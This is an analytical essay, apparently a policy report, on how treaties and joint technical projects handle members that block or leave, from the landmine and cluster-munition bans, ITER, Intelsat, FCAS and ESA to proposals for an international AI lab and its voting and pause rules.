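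The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, followed by Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The withdrawals took effect six months after each notice, between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. All 27 European Union members had belonged to the ban, and 22 still do. Among NATO's 32 members, the number in the ban fell from 31 to 26.

The governments argue that because Russia never joined the mine ban and has mined large parts of Ukraine, the ban would restrict only the defender. A government that expects to be outnumbered wants anything that slows an advance.

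The armed forces of three of these countries had recently said otherwise. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, opposed leaving, saying that mines were only a small part of an obstacle, did little against mechanised troops, and needed soldiers to watch the minefields day and night. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024, three months before the ministers' announcement, that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard anti-personnel mines as a critical capability.

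The *Monitor* sets this advice beside the ministers' statement, and the contrast suggests that mines mattered less to the decision than showing resolve and keeping options open. The ministers may still have been right, because the Estonian commander spoke only of current needs and European governments had since become less certain about their future security. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and was one of at least 22 members that publicly expressed concern about the departures.

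The treaty's exit rule may have led them to leave sooner. A member at war cannot leave until the war is over, so one that fears an attack has to leave while it is still at peace. Finland's prime minister said that his country faced no immediate military threat and that leaving would let it prepare.

The departing governments have moved quickly towards rearming. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, with production due to start as early as the end of 2026. That is more than a quarter of the number all members together have destroyed since 1999. Polish officials have mentioned laying mines along the border and selling them to allies, according to The National (2026). Finland plans to start making a million mines in 2028, about as many as it destroyed after joining. Latvia and Lithuania have said they also intend to develop or acquire mines.

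### Ukraine's suspension and Lebanon's accession

Ukraine could not legally leave in the same way because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it told the UN that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Under a bill in its parliament, the suspension would last until the war with Russia ended. Ukraine has since made and used new anti-personnel mines, including 3D-printed and drone-dropped types.

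The treaty's text gives several grounds for calling this unlawful. Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use the mines, and they may not attach reservations. And if a member could suspend the treaty during a war, the rule against wartime exits would have no effect.

Ukraine's lawyers therefore relied on the general law of treaties. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised not to use force against Ukraine. According to the bill, Ukraine had counted on this promise when it signed the landmine ban, and Russia's invasion had removed the basis for Ukraine's consent.

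The argument has some moral force, but the legal test is strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent. Parties to a treaty about a weapon of war can hardly claim that they did not foresee the outbreak of war. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea by Hungary in a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, holding that the rule applied only in exceptional cases.

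Other members have done little about it. The *Monitor* calls the public reaction of governments to the treaty's recent troubles "relatively muted". Few want to accuse a country under invasion, and some are arming it. They could vote to send a fact-finding mission, but the treaty provides no penalty. If they keep quiet, the next member at war can cite Ukraine as a precedent, and the ban on leaving during a war will be weaker than the text suggests.

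Lebanon, by contrast, joined the ban on 1 May 2026 while fighting continued in the country, and the treaty entered into force for it on 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Its government had shown interest since the early 2000s but had cited the security situation as an obstacle. Lebanon has never produced or exported the mines, and at the end of 2024 at least 15.79 square kilometres of its land were still contaminated.

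Lebanon and Poland have different concerns about mines, which helps explain both decisions. In Lebanon, mines mostly endanger the country's own farmers, and membership supports its case for clearance money. Poland expects to use its mines against an invading army. The benefits of the ban are local, as they were in 1997, so the threat of invasion can outweigh them for a state that has little land to clear.

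### Cluster munitions after the invasion of Ukraine

The cluster munitions ban has a better compliance record but less influence on states that haven't joined. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the text in 2008. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Clearing land has been slower, and only one member finished in the five years to 2026.

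The convention has 112 members. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 that have not joined, voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting it. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time, and Russia cast the only other vote against it.

Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, where both armies fire them. Campaigners found signs of recent production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania.

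Since 2009 the US Congress has put a moratorium on transfers into the yearly defence budget. But the president may override such limits by declaring military aid vital to American security. Biden did this for Ukraine, approving at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024 without disclosing the quantities.

These transfers affected Lithuania, a member of the ban. Its defence ministry proposed leaving after the United States decided to supply Ukraine with cluster munitions, arguing that the weapons were highly effective, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*, a digest of Baltic news agency reports. The president's office said the ban limited the country's defences and weakened deterrence. Lithuania had never made or used cluster munitions. Its withdrawal, the first from this convention, took effect on 6 March 2025, and at least 47 countries condemned it, according to Human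 Rights Watch (2025).

Supporters of such treaties hope that members' conduct will gradually influence outsiders. In Lithuania's case, an outsider seems to have influenced a member instead. Twelve days after its exit from the cluster munitions ban took effect, Lithuania joined its neighbours in recommending departure from the landmine ban. James Madison University's *Lithuania's Departure from CCM Sparks Concern* (2024) had warned that other countries might follow Lithuania. No other country has yet left the cluster munitions ban, though Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined it.

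States outside the ban also have no duty to report their stocks. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) listed eight such states in Europe, including Türkiye, and saw little evidence that any had significant stocks. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye send Ukraine old American-designed rockets, missiles and shells. These contain more than 10 million submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). Most of the package consists of shells that left American service in 1994.

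bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US congress records show* (2026) points out that Türkiye had long declared it would not use or transfer cluster munitions, and that the notice to Congress does not show that the transfer took place. The plan involves private firms from Bulgaria, which has joined the ban and so must not help anyone transfer these weapons. How strictly Bulgaria reads that duty will show whether the ban can still obstruct a trade between three states outside it.

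### The Arms Trade Treaty loses one exporter and gains another

More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, but the United States has not, although supporters weakened the text largely to bring it in. The Obama administration signed the treaty in September 2013, but the Senate never consented to ratification. In April 2019 President Trump told a National Rifle Association meeting that he was withdrawing the signature, and in July his government notified the UN that it did not intend to join.

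Members have been able to amend the text since the end of 2020 but have not reversed the supporters' concessions. When amendments became possible, several large exporters had already joined on the existing terms and would have had to accept the change.

China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but joined in July 2020. A treaty adopted despite a block can therefore attract sceptics later if they see an advantage in belonging. Part of the advantage for China was that joining set it apart from the United States. It may also have given up little, because Article 7 leaves each exporting government to judge whether its own sales carry an overriding risk.

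Nobody has shown convincingly that the treaty has changed the volume or direction of the arms trade. Total transfers of major weapons were roughly the same in 2020–24 as in the preceding five years, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, while the American share of exports rose from 35% to 43%. Total volume is a poor measure of the treaty's effect because it aims to stop only particular shipments, but refused exports seldom appear in public data. Any effect is also hard to isolate because EU rules had already required European members to apply similar tests since 2008, and the war in Ukraine raised demand across Europe.

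The treaty has influenced court rulings in some member states. In February 2024 an appeals court in The Hague relied on the Arms Trade Treaty and EU rules to order the Dutch government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel. The United States owned the parts and kept them in a warehouse in the Netherlands. The Dutch supreme court later held that the government, not the courts, had to assess the risk, and told it to do so again. Although the United States, the largest potential member, rejected the treaty, the treaty could still interfere with American supply lines, but only because they ran through a member's territory.

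### Do separate treaties let the blockers off?

One objection to all these treaties is that they leave states bound by different rules. Members of the Ottawa treaty, for example, may not use anti-personnel mines at all. The United States, Russia, China and India are bound by the CCW's Amended Protocol II, which lets them use mines under certain conditions. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have joined neither. When armies under different rules fight together, or against each other, their lawyers have to work out which rules apply to whom.

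A study group of the UN's International Law Commission, led by the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, examined this sort of fragmentation and concluded in 2006 that lawyers could manage most conflicts between treaties with existing rules. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, for instance, if two states share only one of two overlapping treaties, that treaty governs their relations. But this rule doesn't give civilians the protections of the stronger treaty in places where only the weaker one applies.

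The political version of the objection is more serious. While everyone negotiates in one body, a government that refuses a ban has to keep defending its refusal to the governments that want one. Once those governments have their own treaty, they turn to carrying it out and recruiting members, and the blocker faces less criticism in the original body. Diplomats, campaigners and money also move to the new treaty. On this view, the landmine and cluster munitions bans relieved Russia and the United States of pressure that might eventually have produced weaker rules that applied to everyone.

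The reply to this objection is that the old bodies were producing nothing anyway. This is nearly true of the Conference on Disarmament, which has negotiated no treaty since the test ban. Staying has not obviously worked better on autonomous weapons, where twelve years of pressure inside the CCW have yet to produce a mandate to negotiate. The objection also assumes that the keen governments stop pressing once they leave, but the CCW began serious work on cluster munitions only after Norway had started a rival process.

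But the CCW did produce an agreement on mines, Amended Protocol II, in 1996. Campaigners thought it far too weak at the time, and it is now the main treaty on anti-personnel mines still binding the five countries that have left the Ottawa treaty. If Poland lays mines along its border, it may not use any that metal detectors cannot find, and it must fence and mark minefields whose mines do not self-destruct.

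Cluster munitions have no similar minimum rules for states outside the ban, because the ban's supporters blocked a proposed CCW protocol in 2011. The protocol's limits would have been weak, since it would not have banned the Turkish shells made under licences that began in 1987. But when Lithuania left the ban in 2025, no other treaty specifically restricted its use of cluster munitions. The general laws of war and a CCW protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a conflict still apply to Lithuania, as they do to Russia and the United States.

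## What happened when jointly run technical projects were blocked?

The states that left the CCW took little with them except their diplomats and some draft texts. A project that builds something also has engineers, contracts, patents and perhaps a half-finished machine, and a member that leaves must work out which of these it can keep. Europe, the United States and Japan have faced this problem over a fusion reactor, a satellite network (Intelsat), two fighter aircraft and a space agency. Some proposals for a joint AI lab are modeled on Intelsat or the physics laboratory CERN.

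### The fusion reactor with two sites

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, designed to produce ten times as much power as it takes to heat the fuel. The United States pulled out at the end of the 1990s, before the project had a site, because Congress stopped funding it. The European Union, Japan and Russia carried on, roughly halved the planned cost and finished the design in 2001. In 2003 the United States returned, and China and South Korea joined.

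The six partners then had to choose a site by consensus. ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015), the organisation's own history of the dispute, describes bids from Canada, France, Japan and Spain. In November 2003, EU research ministers chose the French site, Cadarache, over the Spanish one, and Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions to ITER. The Canadian group withdrew a month later. When ministers met near Washington shortly before Christmas, China and Russia backed Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea backed Rokkasho in northern Japan.

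The dispute soon became political. Spencer Abraham, the US energy secretary, called the Japanese site superior, and the French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, threatened to leave the project and build alone. The New York Times (2004) reported that the French press saw American support for Rokkasho as a reward for Japan's help in Iraq.

In November 2004 the EU's ministers adopted a version of Raffarin's threat as policy. They still wanted all six partners at Cadarache, but if Japan refused, they would build there with whoever chose to join, according to Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005). The funding made this plan believable. France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had offered to contribute more to a European-led project, and the shares that Japan, South Korea and the United States eventually agreed to pay totalled 30% of the construction cost.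 But Achilleas Mitsos, the EU's chief research official, admitted that it would be "a failure if Japan does not participate". An observer close to the talks thought the Europeans had angered Japan and wrongly assumed it would back out.

In March 2005 the EU gave Japan until June to reach a deal on ITER, according to AFP's *EU Gives Japan Until June To Reach Deal On Nuclear Project* (Energy Daily, 2005). The two sides then agreed on what the non-host would receive before they agreed on who would host the project. Their paper of 5 May refers only to a "Host" and a "non-Host". In theory this gave each side a reason to treat the non-host generously, since either could end up in that role. But France took the paper as a sign that Japan was about to concede, while a Japanese official denied ever having suggested that it would, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER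 meeting*.

Japan gave up the site in Moscow on 28 June. European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005) sets out the terms:

- The EU would pay half the construction cost, and the other five partners 10% each.
- Japan would supply 20% of the components and 20% of the staff in return for its 10%, with the extra taken from Europe's share.
- The EU would support a Japanese candidate for director-general and a Japanese bid to host the next reactor.
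- The EU and Japan would each put ¥49 billion (€339 million) into fusion projects in Japan.
- Votes in the ITER Council would follow a weighted scheme that kept the host from dominating it.

Construction was then expected to cost about $5 billion, so Japan would pay about $500 million, and its companies could expect orders worth around twice that. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) reports that Yasuo Shimomura, who led ITER's international team, said Japan gave way because more delay would have damaged ITER and fusion research in general. It also reports that some Japanese scientists were relieved because they feared that hosting ITER would take money from other fields. The threat and the compensation came together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to Japan's decision. But the EU had said it could build without Japan and still made large concessions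 to avoid doing so.

The partners, by then including India, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* in 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union printed it that year. Under Article 6, the Council needs unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, change the cost shares or admit a member. On most other questions, the members try for consensus and, if that fails, vote in proportion to their contributions. Europe, as host, must also agree to any decision on safety and licensing. Article 26 lets any member except the host withdraw after ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

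No member has left ITER since the 2005 bargain, although the project is far behind schedule. In 2024 the organisation scheduled research operations to start in 2034, rather than in the mid-2010s as originally planned. Members contribute mostly by making parts at home and shipping them to Cadarache, so one late or faulty part can delay everyone. The bargain kept the partnership together, but it also spread the work more widely than an engineer would have chosen.

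### Intelsat and its rivals

In August 1964, a group of mostly Western governments set up Intelsat to run one satellite system for the world's international telephone calls and television. Members had votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, the private company that represented the United States, started with 61% and also managed the system. Important decisions needed votes equal to at least the largest member's share plus 12.5 percentage points. Comsat could therefore pass a proposal with the support of members holding 12.5%, while the others, with 39% between them, could not pass one without Comsat.

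European governments disliked this, and the permanent agreements, concluded in 1971 and in force from 1973, reduced American control. Each member's investment now followed its use of the system, and no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes. The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of either four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. A member with 40% could block the first route alone, because the others had only 60%, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second, so no single member had a veto.

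Members had owned the satellites in undivided shares, but Article 3 of the operating agreement, which the legal database CyLaw reproduces, transferred them to Intelsat itself. A member that left could recover money but not take a satellite.

Article XIV(d) was meant to hold the system together. A member that wanted to use separate satellites for international public telecommunications first had to give Intelsat all the relevant information and consult its assembly, where each member state had one vote. The consultation covered technical compatibility and whether the new system would cause "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, according to the text published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. The assembly gave its findings as recommendations, so it could criticise a rival system and delay it by some months but could not stop it.

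In the early 1970s, the lack of a launcher was a stronger constraint than this rule. France and West Germany had built two communications satellites, Symphonie, but had no working rocket to launch them. The United States agreed to launch them on condition that the two countries did not use them for commercial services competing with Intelsat. The satellites went up in 1974 and 1975 as experiments. The episode strengthened the French argument for a European launcher, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. European states set up their own satellite organisation, Eutelsat, in 1977, and its first satellite went up on an Ariane in 1983. The Arab League states launched the first satellite of their system, Arabsat, in 1985.

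The United States then turned against the single system it had promoted. In November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest, and in July 1985 the US telecommunications regulator conditionally authorised several private ones. They could carry customised business networks but could not connect to the public telephone network, whose traffic remained Intelsat's main business. PanAmSat, the first of these systems, launched a satellite in 1988. Peru was its partner in the consultation with Intelsat. The United States lifted the limits on private systems in stages during the 1990s, when undersea fibre-optic cables were also taking much of the telephone traffic.

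States could escape Intelsat's rules without leaving it. Eutelsat's members and the United States stayed in and kept their votes. This made the break-up gentler than a formal split but weakened Intelsat just as surely, because the members deciding its future also had interests in its competitors. In 1998 Intelsat moved several satellites to New Skies, a new company in the Netherlands. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. The members amended the Intelsat agreement that November, and in July 2001 the satellites and the business passed to a private company.

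A small treaty organisation, ITSO, remains to protect the public side of the system. Its member governments no longer run the satellites, but they still have an interest in the radio frequencies and orbital positions that the private company uses. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) considers what happens if the company gives these up, goes bankrupt or wants to sell them.

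### Two European fighters

In 1983 the air forces of Britain, France, Italy, Spain and West Germany agreed on an outline for a common fighter. France wanted a lighter aircraft than the others did, because it had to land on French aircraft carriers. France also wanted its manufacturer, Dassault, to lead the design and reportedly asked for close to half the work. On 2 August 1985, Britain, Italy and West Germany decided in Turin to go ahead without France. Spain hesitated and joined them in September.

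France could leave the joint fighter project because Dassault was already building a demonstrator, the Rafale. It flew in July 1986, before the other four countries had signed a development contract. Snecma could supply the engine and Thomson-CSF the radar, so France needed no foreign company for the main parts. By 2013 the Rafale programme had cost the French state roughly €46 billion. The other countries built the Eurofighter, with development shares of 33% each for Britain and West Germany, 21% for Italy and 13% for Spain. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s and still compete for export orders.

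The remaining partners faced a crisis in 1992, when the German defence minister, Volker Rühe, tried to abandon the Eurofighter because of its cost. Germany had no national fighter to use instead, and by December it had settled for a cheaper version of the Eurofighter.

France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a fighter, accompanying drones and a shared data network called the combat cloud, which would cost about €100 billion and be ready around 2040. By the summer of 2026 the governments had committed about €3.4 billion but had not produced a demonstrator that could fly, according to *The Death of FCAS*, an article in the newsletter The French Dispatch.

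Dassault led the work on the fighter, and Airbus represented Germany and Spain. Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* (2026) reports that Dassault wanted 80% of the project, while the German side insisted on the equal shares in the existing agreements. Dassault also refused to give Airbus patents or sensitive information, according to a report by the German broadcaster ZDF cited in Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*.

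The governments' needs also differed. In February 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from a carrier, and Germany did not. President Emmanuel Macron's office answered that those needs had been part of the project from the start. The head of Airbus offered to support two fighters if the governments asked, according to Space Daily's *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'* (2026).

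Merz told Macron on 6 June that they should give up the joint aircraft, and the news became public two days later. Macron's office said the German authorities saw no way to put more pressure on the companies. Neither government had formally vetoed anything, so the project was in effect blocked by two manufacturers, one of which could do without the other. The French Dispatch argues that Germany and Airbus had prepared a replacement while blaming France in public. Airbus later formed a group of German and Spanish companies, Team Gen 6, which the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN describes as continuing without France. But any company would have made plans after months of deadlock, so the group's formation is weak evidence of a plot.

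At the end of 2026, the three former partners are in very different positions:

| Country | Plan | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| France | A national fighter, the ACF, built by Dassault, Safran and Thales | Prototype phase from 2027, series development from 2029, first missions in 2040 |
| Germany | Join the British-Italian-Japanese fighter, GCAP, or start a new project, probably with Sweden's Saab | Decision by the end of March 2027; GCAP due around 2035, a new aircraft in the early 2040s |
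| Spain | No project of its own; likely to follow Germany | Waiting for Berlin |

The French dates for 2027 and 2029 come from Lausson's *Successeur du Rafale* (2026). French air force chief General Jérôme Bellanger told parliament that the joint years "haven't been wasted" and that France would use what its teams had learned about stealth, drones and the combat cloud. He still wants to work with Germany on the cloud so that the two countries' aircraft can fight together. Dassault's chief executive says he can develop the fighter for well under €50 billion, according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). But his company would be selling the fighter, and the €100 billion for FCAS also covered drones and the network, so the two figures don't show that going alone is cheaper.

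Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, acknowledged that the country has the money but cannot build a fighter alone, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). He also worries that Germany's entry could delay GCAP, which the present members would hardly accept. A report by German officials prefers a new project because the GCAP partners have already divided the work, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar qué hace con* (2026). On 30 November Merz said in Rome that GCAP was one of two options and that the German and Italian defence ministers would discuss it with industry.

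After the 1985 split, France and its former partners each produced an aircraft. The partners could do so because they included Britain, which had its own demonstrator and could lead the design. In 2026 Germany and Spain have many of the suppliers but no company that has recently designed a fighter alone. France can leave from much the same position as in 1985, but its partners are less able to design a fighter without it.

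### The European Space Agency's optional programmes

In the 1960s, the European body ELDO divided work on its Europa launcher by country, with Britain building the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. In 1968 Britain announced that it would stop paying once its existing commitments ended. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and ELDO's members cancelled it in 1973. Technical failures were much of the reason, but Britain's doubts also left the project short of money and without a committed builder for the first stage.

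The European Space Agency (ESA) grew out of a bargain struck that July. France wanted a launcher, Germany wanted Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American space shuttle, and Britain wanted a communications satellite for ships. Each agreed to pay the largest share of the project it wanted and a smaller amount towards the others. France paid nearly two-thirds of the cost of the launcher, Ariane, and Germany paid more than half the cost of Spacelab.

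The ESA Convention, which members signed in May 1975, made this a permanent rule. All members must pay for the science programme and the agency's basic running costs, in proportion to national income. Launchers, Earth observation, human spaceflight and most other work are optional. A member takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it is not interested. Each member has one vote in the Council, but a member that stays out of a programme cannot vote on matters that concern only that programme. If a programme's costs rise more than 20% above the agreed figure, a participant may withdraw from it, and the others decide whether to continue.

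The rule was seriously tested in November 1987, when ministers met in The Hague to approve a larger rocket, Ariane 5, a small crewed spaceplane called Hermes, and Columbus, a laboratory for the planned space station. Britain thought the plans too expensive and refused to join Ariane 5 or Hermes. If the whole package had required consensus, Britain could have blocked it. Instead the others went ahead, and Britain stayed in the agency and kept funding the programmes it liked. Ariane 5 flew from 1996 to 2023. Hermes never flew, because France and Germany gave it up in the early 1990s as its costs grew.

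ESA's members can still veto the budget for its compulsory activities, which requires unanimous agreement, but most of the agency's money goes to optional programmes. In November 2025 its 23 members pledged about €22 billion for the following three years, including more than €5 billion from Germany. An unwilling state can reduce the total, but it can't block the others' projects.

This freedom is expensive, however. ESA places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to what that country pays, under a rule called geographical return. Governments would probably contribute less without it, but it spreads work among more factories than a project needs. Letting states opt out also works only if the programme can survive without them. Britain paid a small part of the cost of Ariane and could be spared, but there would have been no Ariane 5 if France had refused to pay. A fusion reactor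 has one site, so letting states choose their programmes would not have settled the argument between Cadarache and Rokkasho.

### What a departing member needed

The members that left, or could credibly threaten to, had three things in common, to varying degrees. The first was an industry that could complete the project. France had one in 1985 and still has one. European companies could have built most of ITER, and American firms already made communications satellites. Britain, by contrast, could leave Ariane 5 because it didn't want its own rocket and could buy launches from others.

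Money was the second factor, and it mattered more for threatening to leave than for leaving. The EU's promise to build ITER without Japan would have meant little if four countries had not offered to cover the funding gap. Money is also the main uncertainty for the new French fighter. TecnoAndroid's *Dassault Rafale F5, il caccia che guiderà sciami di droni stealth* reports that the French government is open to funding from other countries but wants to keep control. Germany found in 1992 and again in 2026 that money is not enough without industrial capacity.

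The third was results that a member could take along, which depend heavily on how a project divides its work. Each ITER partner had received the complete 2001 design and could have started building from it. The ITER agreement also gives all members equal access to the knowledge the project produces. China has used its membership to learn while building its own experimental reactor in Hefei. In FCAS, the companies kept much of their knowledge to themselves, so each left mainly with its own work. Dassault took away what it needed for a fighter, while Airbus took experience of drones and networks but not Dassault's patents.

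Sharing results widely makes it easier for any member to leave, because each could continue alone, but it also gives members less reason to fear being cheated, which may have been the worse problem in FCAS. Sharing has not led to a break-up in ITER, perhaps because a fusion reactor is so expensive and its commercial value so distant that no member gained much by finishing first. Satellites, by contrast, were profitable within a few years, and Intelsat's members started competing systems while they still belonged to it.

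## Would a blocked joint AI lab split in the same way?

No group of governments has built a joint AI lab. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop the most capable AI systems. We can therefore only infer how a joint lab would handle a blocked decision from the rules people have proposed for one, the older joint projects, and who holds the chips, engineers and money that a departing member would need.

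### What governments have set up so far

In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

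Neither step gives one government a say in what the other's companies build. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

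China has founded its own international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the Shanghai-based body on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founding states at 38. Kommersant notes that none of them belongs to the G7 or the European Union. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa, while India has stayed out.

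WAICO's founders avoided a pure consensus rule. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries for consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founders voted, 26 could overrule the other 12, so China has no formal veto. Unlike a joint lab, WAICO mainly coordinates standards, trains specialists and arranges joint projects, and it covers only civilian AI. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics at its first summit, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. A member that lost a vote on such matters would have little reason to leave.

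The Western-led bodies differ in membership and purpose. The Global Partnership on AI, for example, expects its members to share democratic values, and its work centres on responsible development. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 international AI bodies and agreements and found that no existing organisation combined membership open to every state with an agenda built around development. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they wrote before the founding agreement gave WAICO a charter and voting rules.

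The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without formal authority. Observers see its rival as Pax Silica, an American initiative that aims to keep AI and chip supply chains safe from China. In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. With two groups already forming, the founders of a joint lab would probably have to start from one of them.

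### Who would decide in the proposed labs

Most proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of skilled people in almost every field. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single lab with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would ban training any model elsewhere with more than a set amount of computing, and the suggested limit was 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Members would also restrict exports of AI chips to non-member states.

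The lab would increase its systems' abilities slowly and stop if it could not prove them safe. But Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and gave no voting rule, so they left open who would decide whether a system had been proven safe. That decision is the one most likely to divide the members. *Taking control* (2023) ties a later version of the plan to a global cap on computing. Development would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe, with no mention of how many would have to agree.

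*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a rule that stopped Intelsat's members from indefinitely blocking decisions on budgets, contracts and launches. The United States at first needed 12.5% of the votes on top of its own to pass such a decision. After 60 days without agreement, it needed only another 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The European members could delay a decision but not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

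Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. It names nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow equity:

| Holder | Share of equity |
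|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. These include deploying a model and releasing its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Four of the nine founders could therefore block a deployment, and so could the United States by itself.

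Starting a training run is not on the list of major decisions. The United States could apparently start or stop one without anyone's consent, within a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. Forethought deliberately gave other countries influence over only a few decisions, so that the project would suit Washington and not be slowed by bureaucracy.

The limits on American power are also weaker than they look. Companies could buy non-voting equity. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founding members agree, which the draft treaty text attached to the proposal omits.

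"CERN for AI" is a label for several plans modeled on the European physics laboratory. At CERN each member state has one vote and most decisions need only a simple majority, so no single member can block them. The United States would be unlikely to accept such a rule for a lab built largely on American technology. Forethought also thinks CERN is a poor match because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, while CERN does basic science.

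In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt development towards superintelligence, not to set up a joint lab. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks advanced AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

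An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would need consensus for every "proactive" decision, and each member could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical staff. If the two governments disagreed, the existing rules would stay in place, so neither could relax the halt alone.

But either government could also prevent the other from tightening it, which would matter more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after two years a run at the same 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. The draft restricts AI research partly to slow this down. The director-general could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30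 days unless the council approved it. The conditions for ending the halt might include a globally monitored AI project, so a joint lab could eventually come from this agreement.

### A blocked launch and a blocked pause

Members of a joint lab could disagree over going ahead or over stopping, and a split would have very different results in each case.

Suppose the lab needs consensus to train or deploy a new system, and one member blocks the launch because it thinks the system is unsafe or fears how another member will use it. Members that want to go ahead can leave, and one of them may be able to finish the work alone. In that respect an advanced AI system is close to a best-shot good. The departing member could get most of what the joint lab would have produced, and the objection would only have delayed the system.

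A pause is blocked when some members want the lab to stop training or running a system it has already started on, but cannot get the others to agree. The cautious members can leave and stop their own work, but the rest will carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A pause by a small country would gain no time. Restraint is closer to a weakest-link good here, because one developer that continues can undo it.

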